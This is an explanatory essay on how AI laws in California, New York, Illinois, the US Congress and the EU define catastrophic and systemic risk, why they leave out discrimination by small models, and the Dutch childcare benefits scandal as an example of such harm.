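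SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would probably have covered the autonomous version of this fraud. It required only $500 million in damage and "limited" human oversight, and its clause on crimes committed by models did not require the damage to come from a single incident. The law California later passed is narrower on fraud than SB 1047, which Newsom had criticised for neglecting real threats.

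The job rejections would fall outside the definition even if a court treated lost wages as property, because wrongful rejection is not on the list of causes. They would still be excluded if one faulty software update rejected all million people in an afternoon and the court accepted that as a single incident. To include them, the legislature would have to add unlawful discrimination to the list.

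There is a case for the single-incident condition. Little can be done after an attack on a power grid, whereas banks and police can respond to a wave of fraud after the first few thousand victims. Without the condition, small misuses over several years might add up to $1 billion for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, and a rule meant for rare disasters would end up covering everyday crime. But sometimes only the developer is able to add up the small harms. A victim's bank sees a few payments, while the company running the model may be able to see the same script in half a million conversations.

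SB 53 would not entitle victims to compensation even if their harm met its definition of catastrophe. The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The 51 people injured in the cyberattack would have to rely on ordinary injury law, and the rejected applicants on employment law. SB 53 expressly preserves their rights under those laws. If discrimination were added to the list of causes, large developers would have to plan for it and report sufficiently large incidents. That might prevent some harm, but it would not entitle applicants to lost wages.

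Developers must also report a few kinds of event far smaller than a catastrophe. For example, a developer must tell the state if a frontier model escapes control and injures one person. The legislature evidently waived the minimum of 50 victims for events that looked like warnings of something worse. A single biased rejection can also be a warning, because the same model may be rejecting thousands of other people for the same reason, but the statute doesn't treat it as one.

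### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2025 and then replaced its text with one much closer to California's. The new text's definition of catastrophic risk has the same figures, single-incident condition and causes as SB 53's. Illinois also adopted a definition that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical to the other two. All three states' definitions would therefore include the invented cyberattack but not the frauds or job rejections.

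The states differ in what they require of the developers they select. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main planning and audit duties from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
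| Registration with the state | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |

The audit is the largest addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's planning and transparency requirements. Since the plan concerns only catastrophic risk, an audit could find a company fully compliant even if its model discriminated against job applicants.

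New York has put more into administration. Large developers will fund a supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services, which may require additional reports without new legislation. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the office had opened registration and that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a separate enforcement unit. These specialised staff will enforce a statute that has no provision on discrimination. The legislature also ruled out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act but left people's rights under other laws intact.

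### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published the text of Anthropic's draft federal bill, whose figures for deaths and damage are almost the same as the states'. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. If so, the draft would drop murder, extortion and theft from California's list, and a single fraud worth $2 billion would not qualify unless it also involved one of those three causes.

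The figures that determine which risks a developer must plan for and report in California also determine, in Anthropic's draft, when the federal government may stop a company from releasing or using a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

Safety advocates objected mainly that this would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin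 thought a blocking order would probably be harder to get under the bill than under existing law.

The evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

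Other critics objected to putting any number on deaths. Truthdig ran the headline *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently wasn't a problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the proposal let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

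The charge of "free kills" is wrong if taken literally. A threshold for blocking a model does not permit anyone to kill people below it, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic's draft would abolish criminal law or lawsuits over deaths. Most safety rules that use numbers could be mocked in a similar way, since some accident will always fall just short of the threshold. But the objection is stronger against Anthropic's draft than against SB 53. If a model threatened 40 lives, SB 53 would let a Californian developer leave that risk out of its plan but would not stop anyone else from acting, whereas Anthropic's draft would give federal officials no power to keep the model off the market.

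Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies that it had been promoting since June. After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. The reported concessions did not include changing the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

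Neither group of critics was mainly concerned with discrimination. For a rejected job applicant, the most important part of the draft is a little-noticed exception that would preserve state laws on civil rights and child safety. If the draft had overridden those laws too, it would have removed existing protection from people harmed in ways it did not cover.

### Proposals in Congress

When the draft leaked, the main bill before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It too is about catastrophic risk. As Hashim describes the July version, independent evaluators would assess companies' models and practices for such risks under federal standards or licences, and the bill would override state frontier laws but leave child-safety laws and some others in place.

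By early December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot. His ban would depend on what a system can do rather than on expected deaths, but it would still leave out a simple hiring tool, as a threshold of 10^26 operations does.

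The SAFE AI Act might cover some smaller harms, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text sets no minimum loss, a person who lost $3,000 to a frontier company's malfunctioning agent could have a claim even if no one else was harmed. Someone who lost the same sum to a criminal using a model that worked as intended would have a much weaker claim.

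## The EU's list of systemic risks and its postponed rules on discrimination

The American frontier laws leave discrimination to other statutes. The EU's AI Act covers both catastrophe and discrimination, but through separate sets of duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks. Companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring have other duties, which apply regardless of the model's size. Since the Act passed in 2024, a group of experts has narrowed the list of systemic risks that developers must always assess, and legislators have postponed most of the duties on sensitive uses.

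### Capability and use

The European Commission's online version of the AI Act includes the amendments of July 2026. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

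The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It takes the number of users into account, so a fairly small model with a very large audience could qualify, but only if the Commission designates it individually.

The duties on sensitive uses have no compute threshold. An annex to the Act lists "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit as examples. The Commission's *Employment* page explains that hiring is on the list because AI systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024.

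The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The employer or bank that uses the system has lighter duties, which include telling people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Telling them would address one problem that Raman and colleagues raised, which is that rejected applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about.

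A developer can exempt a system on the list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task, as long as the developer documents this conclusion and registers the system. Tools that profile people can't use this exception, and ranking job applicants normally involves profiling. Very simple software might fall outside the law because Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude some uses of logistic regression. The tiny screening tool that can wrongly reject 100,000 people might therefore fall outside the law because of its statistical method, but not because of its size.

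Both sets of duties can apply to the same product. If a software company builds a CV-ranking tool on a frontier model, the model's developer must deal with systemic risks and the company must deal with bias in hiring. If the company trains its own small model instead, only the hiring duties apply.

### How the list of systemic risks narrowed

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

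The EU definition, unlike California's definition of catastrophe, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a European developer clearly has to weigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths, which may or may not be "material" under California's statute.

Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, mentions discriminatory content. It also lists bias and discrimination among the dangers that international work on AI had identified, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

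Developers needed more specific guidance. According to the European Commission, its AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write a code of practice, and more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. The resulting Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, but a developer that signs it gets a simpler way to show compliance.

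The third draft, published in March 2025, divided the risks into those that every signatory had to assess and those it could choose to consider. Risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, became optional. The final version appeared that July. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require every signatory to assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
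- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables persuasion or deception that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Of the systemic risks on the list, harmful manipulation is the closest to harms that are already happening. Its description includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. It also includes deception aimed at a large population, which could plausibly cover mass fraud. Unlike California's definition, the Code doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might have to plan for something like the hypothetical 500,000 frauds of $3,000 each. But this would help only if the criminals used a model with systemic risk,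 and the category wouldn't cover a biased hiring tool, because such a tool doesn't manipulate anyone.

### How other risks can return to the list

A signatory can't stop at the four fixed risks. Samwald and colleagues also set out a process for finding others:

1. The developer lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It must draw on five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy and economic security.
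2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Possible sources include discriminatory bias in the model and the number of people who use it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It puts each systemic risk through the same process as the fixed four. The developer works out scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and reduces it if not.

So if a developer decides that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, it must treat that risk as seriously as the risk of the model helping someone build a nuclear weapon. But that decision is difficult to reach. The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk and several others that strengthen the case. The table shows how most of them apply to a model that could help build a biological weapon and to a frontier model that many employers use to rank job applicants.

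| Characteristic | Help with a biological weapon | Biased ranking of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably | Doubtful, since much smaller models also discriminate |
| Essential: significant impact on the EU market | Yes, if an attack succeeds | Yes, if enough employers rely on the model |
| Essential: can spread at scale through products built on the model | Yes | Yes |
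| Contributing: grows with capability | Probably | Unclear, since better models may also make fewer errors |
| Contributing: grows with reach | Partly | Yes |
| Contributing: hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Partly, since a later job offer doesn't restore lost years of work |
| Contributing: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes | Arguably, since one flawed model can affect every employer that uses it |

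Discrimination fits this list fairly well except for the first row, which is decisive if "specific" means that only the most capable models can pose the risk.

The developer first decides which risks to list, and it has a reason to keep the list short because every extra risk means more work. For example, the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most model evaluations. But the developer has to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when it compiles the list, so officials could publish evidence of discrimination by frontier models and then ask why a company had left discrimination out.

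### The negotiators' objection

In March 2025, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included the Parliament's lead negotiator and the former Spanish minister who had represented the national governments. They wrote that assessing risks to rights and democracy was never meant to be optional, and called the change dangerous and undemocratic. Civil-society groups made similar objections.

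The negotiators argued that the experts had applied one test twice. They said the Act uses capability and reach to select models, and the developer of a selected model must then assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms must assess their effects on fundamental rights without anyone first showing that those effects are specific to platforms of that size. They also denied that a code of practice could narrow a law, which raises a separate question about who may choose which harms developers must assess.

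The experts read the Act to mean that a systemic risk must come from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models, and the Commission describes the Act the same way. If an old CV-sorting program discriminates as badly as a frontier model, the discrimination isn't specific to the frontier model's capabilities.

Part of the Act's text clearly supports the experts. The definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so capability matters for identifying risks as well as for selecting models. The negotiators quoted the later part of the definition, which names fundamental rights, but didn't explain what effect the earlier words have. Under Recital 111, too, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

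But the strict reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to designate models. Recital 111 allows for a model to have systemic risk because of its reach. If the Commission designated a model with modest capabilities because millions of people use it, then under the strict reading none of its risks would be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its developer would have a legal duty to assess systemic risks that the model didn't have, which legislators can't have meant. Under Recital 110, systemic risks also grow with a model's reach and depend on its fairness, which makes little sense if discrimination can never be a systemic risk.

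The strict reading would also exclude some risks that the experts included. Small models can write persuasive lies and help with simple cyberattacks, and a frontier model is more dangerous because it can do these things better and on a larger scale. If that difference of degree is enough to include manipulation, it should be enough to include discrimination too.

A more workable test is whether the advanced capabilities add substantially to the risk. Biased CV sorting would mostly fail this test, because older software already does it. An AI agent that finds, interviews and rejects candidates with no human involved might pass, since employers would trust only a very capable model with the whole process. This reading gives the word "specific" a purpose without removing fundamental rights from the definition.

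Under this test, the definition does filter out some risks, as the experts said, but the negotiators were right that a developer can't ignore fundamental rights altogether. The final Code is closer to the Act than the third draft was, because signatories must now consider risks to rights before deciding whether those risks are systemic. Only the EU's courts can settle what the definition means. Even if the courts sided entirely with the negotiators, the duty would fall only on developers of models with systemic risk. A company selling a small hiring tool would have nothing new to do, since its duties come from the rules on high-risk uses.

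### The delay

Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them by sixteen months. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

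| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Most duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
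| Ban on AI "nudifier" apps | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on the largest models on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on 2 August. An employer with a biased hiring tool would have come under the new rules the same day if the rules on discrimination had not been postponed.

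The rules were delayed mainly because the supporting work wasn't ready. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which together had made compliance more expensive than expected. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, a company must make its system suitably accurate, and standards specify how to measure accuracy and what to document. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was due on 2 February 2026 but appeared only in May, as *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) describes.

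Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. On this view, the same demanding rules will take effect later.

A small software company could reasonably complain about having to meet requirements that officials hadn't yet explained, but that doesn't justify postponing all of them. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, so legislators could have let that duty start on time. The legislators also said the changes kept the level of protection the same, which is hard to accept when applicants must wait another sixteen months for it.

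The high-risk rules, which cover discrimination, were always likely to take longer to put in place than the duties for general-purpose models, whatever legislators thought was more important. One office in Brussels supervises a few dozen developers of large models, while the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries to supervise a very large number of companies. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule even though the code explaining them was late too, but this does not necessarily mean that the EU cares more about catastrophe than about discrimination.

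The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties start. These systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, and companies may keep selling new copies of the old version. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. The results for some hypothetical products follow.

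| Product | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool first sold in January 2028 | When it goes on sale |
| CV-ranking tool first sold in March 2027, design unchanged | Never |
| The same tool, significantly redesigned in June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Benefits-scoring tool for public authorities, first sold in March 2027, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |

Software companies revise their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption. But the exemption could give a company a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make its tool fairer.

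### What other law covers until December 2027

Companies that use AI are still subject to older law in the meantime. The EU's Racial Equality Directive, in force since 2000, prohibits discrimination by race or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection and services offered to the public, including loans. It applies to the bank whose model rejects creditworthy people from one ethnic group, however small the model is. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the bank intended harm.

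If the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to get because the applicant sees only their own refusal, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of decisions that the bank holds. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, although the employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence against it.

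EU law prohibits employment discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, but its general directive on these grounds doesn't cover loans. If the bank's model rejected disabled people instead, they would depend largely on national law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps in a different way, by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can usually contest it and ask for a human to review it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Omnibus leaves the GDPR in place.

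These rights belong to individuals and are less useful against a pattern of discrimination. A human reviewer can correct one refusal without noticing that the model rejects members of a group too often. The protection against automated decisions also does not apply when a person makes a genuine decision with the software's help, even if that person usually follows its recommendations. In its overview of the Act, the Commission describes existing legislation as giving some protection but not enough.

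The Omnibus removes one obstacle to finding bias. Suppose a tool rejects 30% of 9,000 applicants from the majority and 45% of 1,000 applicants from a minority. The gap isn't visible in the overall rejection rate of 31.5%. To see it, the company has to know which applicants belong to the minority, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Omnibus lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias if other data won't do, and if they protect the records and delete them afterwards. This permission already applies, but it doesn't oblige companies to look for bias, and the Act's duty to check high-risk systems for it is among the rules postponed.

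Equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, can ask the authorities that supervise the AI Act for documents that companies keep under it. But until December 2027, the Act won't require companies to create most of the documents about hiring or credit systems that an equality body would want. For now, these bodies have to rely on whatever powers national law gives them.

Other law still applies to the biased bank, and a victim who proves discrimination can win compensation. But during the delay, the Act doesn't require the bank to look for bias before it refuses anyone a loan. Victims can't easily make up for this by suing, because to start a case they would need the evidence that the bank has no duty under the Act to collect.

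### The ban on nudifier apps

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can act quickly on a harm that small models cause. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

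The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such images. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions can include filters on requests, limits on use and a way to report abuse. A company that sells a general image generator can therefore comply by taking effective measures, but prohibiting such images in its terms of use isn't enough if it ignores what customers do.

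A compute threshold would have been useless for this purpose. People have adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images. Its developers reported that training the first public version took about 150,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, about a sixtieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

Legislators could write this ban quickly because producing the output is nearly always wrong. They couldn't do the same for hiring tools, because employers may lawfully rank applicants and only some rankings discriminate. Someone has to measure the results and decide how much difference between groups is too much, which requires the standards, records and supervisors that the EU hasn't finished preparing.

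The ban applies to businesses and organisations that use a banned system, but the Act's definition of a user excludes private individuals acting for personal purposes. A teenager who makes a fake image of a classmate at home would not be fined under the AI Act, but would face criminal law if national law covers it. The ban aims to remove the tools from the market, so it will do less about models people have already downloaded.

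### A biological model below the threshold

The EU's threshold can also miss dangers of the kind it was meant to catch. In June 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. A user can describe part of a protein and let the model fill in the rest, much as a language model completes a sentence. The company used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the most similar known fluorescent protein.

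This ability could help researchers design medicines, but it might also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus. Nobody has shown that ESM3 makes such an attack practical, and an attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment. Because of the possible misuse, EvolutionaryScale excluded data on viruses and some toxins when training the openly released version.

The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is more than ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked order, so the order's reporting duty would have covered a model of this kind. The same amount of compute is about a ninth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

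Lowering the EU's threshold to 10^24 still wouldn't bring ESM3 under the duties on systemic risk, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines normally require such models to generate text, speech, images or video, whereas ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the drafters had thought about biology, but those criteria don't apply to a purely biological model.

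The Act's duties on high-risk uses do not cover protein design either. The annex listing those uses includes areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and this exemption might cover some biological tools even if legislators lowered every threshold.

ESM3 could still come under the Code indirectly. When developers of frontier models assess the risk of biological weapons, they must consider which tools their models can use, including other AI models. If a developer connects its chatbot to ESM3, it must assess whether the two together would help someone build a weapon. But neither the Code nor the Act requires anyone to assess that risk when a trained biologist uses ESM3 directly, without a chatbot.

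## Mass harm from a small model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The biased hiring and lending tools discussed so far were hypothetical, but Dutch tax officials used a real model of similar size to help decide which parents to investigate. Parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare, and for more than a decade officials wrongly ordered many of them to pay it back. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of parents. Most had low incomes, and a disproportionate number came from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

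### How the model chose applications

About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, which was too many for officials to check by hand. From 2013 the tax authority used what it called a risk-classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines this as a system for scoring applications according to their risk of being inaccurate. It worked roughly as follows:

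1. The model learned patterns from earlier applications that were known to be correct or incorrect.
2. It gave each application a risk score based on facts about the applicant.
3. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand.
4. They asked those parents for evidence and could stop payments while they investigated.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not citizenship, so a foreign parent could get a higher score for something irrelevant to the claim. Income was another input. The officials who reviewed an application did not know why its score was high, so they could not easily spot a bad reason.

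A model that keeps learning can also make bias worse. Suppose 10% of applications contain an error, whatever the applicant's citizenship, but officials check 20% of foreign applications and only 5% of Dutch ones. They will find errors in 2% of all foreign applications and 0.5% of all Dutch ones. If the model then treats every unchecked application as correct, it will learn to rate foreign applicants as four times as risky. Removing citizenship from the inputs may not solve this, because a proxy such as a postcode can carry much of the same information.

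### What the recovery rules added

The largest losses came from what officials did after a high score, which did not in itself cost anyone money. Suppose a parent received €12,000 in benefit for a year, had to contribute €1,000 of their own money, and could prove only €900 of that contribution. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, the parent had no right to any benefit that year and owed the whole €12,000. If officials also decided that the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused an affordable payment plan.

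Officials also chose many parents without using the model. They sometimes stopped benefits for all clients of a childminding agency they suspected of fraud. In the best-known case, this affected about 300 families. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

The compensation scheme makes it impossible to count the model's victims separately. A common ground for compensation is that officials were biased against a parent, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible for compensation, lists five signs of this:

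- stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case;
- demanding too many documents;
- conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- not asking for missing information;
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five concern the conduct of officials, and a parent can qualify whether or not the model selected them.

The model therefore affected who came under suspicion, while the recovery rules largely determined how much they lost. A fair model that sent the same number of honest parents into the same process would have done about as much total damage, spread differently between groups. With milder rules, the biased model would still have been discriminatory, but most of its victims would have faced an unjustified check and perhaps a small bill. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry report, also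 puts the wider failure first. Its first conclusion attributes the scandal to wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law. An earlier parliamentary committee had found violations of the basic principles of the rule of law, and the Dutch cabinet called the affair a black page in the government's history.

### The size of the harm

Most official figures below come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation. The spending figures come from the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the minister's answers to parliament's finance committee.

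| At the end of 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied for compensation | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Parents paid at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Average basic award | about €40,400 |
| Basic compensation paid | more than €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the programme so far | about €6.9 billion |
| Budget for the whole programme (March 2026) | €11.3 billion |

The basic award includes 25% of the sum at issue for material harm and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted, and the state raises any award below €30,000 to that amount. Basic awards make up about a quarter of the spending. The programme also pays for further losses, debts, help from local councils and its large staff. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

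Statistics Netherlands counted 1,675 children of recognised victims whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2021. Later counts were higher, partly because the state had recognised more victims. It isn't clear how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal. A later comparison by Statistics Netherlands found that victims were no more likely than similar families to face child-protection measures. Reviewing individual files might answer the question for some families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all the files would not go ahead for now.

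A court ruling of 25 November 2026 shows how separate decisions could add up within one family. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother over eight years, and that she lost her home twice. Officials took part of the money from her housing, healthcare and child benefits. *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* (Blik op nieuws) reports that the court in The Hague called the result a snowball effect. The court held the state liable to her children as well, but stressed that the case was exceptional and the ruling did not cover every victim's children.

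### Why no catastrophe-focused threshold would apply

The tax authority has not published the model's training compute, but a generous estimate is possible. Assume that it learned from five years of monthly records for all 583,000 households, which makes about 35 million records. Assume also that each record had 100 inputs, that training took 100 passes over the data, and that each pass needed 6 operations per input:

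(3.5 × 10^7) × 100 × 100 × 6 ≈ 2 × 10^12 FLOP

One A100 chip at full speed could do this training in less than a hundredth of a second. The true amount of compute is probably lower, because the model could learn little from applications that nobody had checked. A more complicated type of model would need more. But even if training took 1,000 times as much compute and officials repeated it every month for six years, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly one 66-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model was also built for a single task, so the duties on general-purpose models would not have applied to it, whatever its size.

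The money lost may well exceed the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophe. With 43,753 recognised victims, an average loss of about $23,000 is enough to reach that threshold. The basic awards alone total more than €1.7 billion, but they are an imperfect measure of losses because about 60% of recognised parents received exactly the €30,000 minimum, which may be more than some of them lost.

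The newspaper NRC also reported that at least 20,000 of the recipients were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The minister, Sandra Palmen, rejects this, arguing that the tax authority's records can show that officials sent a parent a letter but not whether the parent replied. If NRC is right and those parents all received the minimum, excluding their payments would leave about €1.1 billion. If they received the average, it would leave about €0.9 billion, which is close to the statutory figure. But awards for further losses are extra. More than 1,700 parents who settled such claims through one foundation received an average of about €76,000 each.

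The scandal would not meet California's definition even if its model had been very large. The losses came from many separate decisions over many years rather than a single incident, and wrongful benefit recovery is not on the statute's list of causes.

The case for the single-incident condition depends on people responding to gradual harm after the first victims. The Dutch state had years to respond and mostly didn't. The tax authority was best able to add up the cases, but it was causing the harm and believed it was catching cheats. Each parent saw only their own demand for repayment. Slow harm gives a government more time to intervene, but the extra time helps only if somebody outside the responsible organisation can see the pattern and has the power to stop the harm.

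### Laws that already applied

Data protection law covered the model regardless of its size. In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, reported that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the model. The government endorsed the report's conclusions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million following a decision dated 25 November 2021, for reasons set out in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021). Computable, a technology magazine, reported that the tax authority should have deleted its data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, six and a half years before the regulator's report and nearly eight years before the fine.

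In 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held data on at least 244,000 people. Officials had consulted the list when building risk models.

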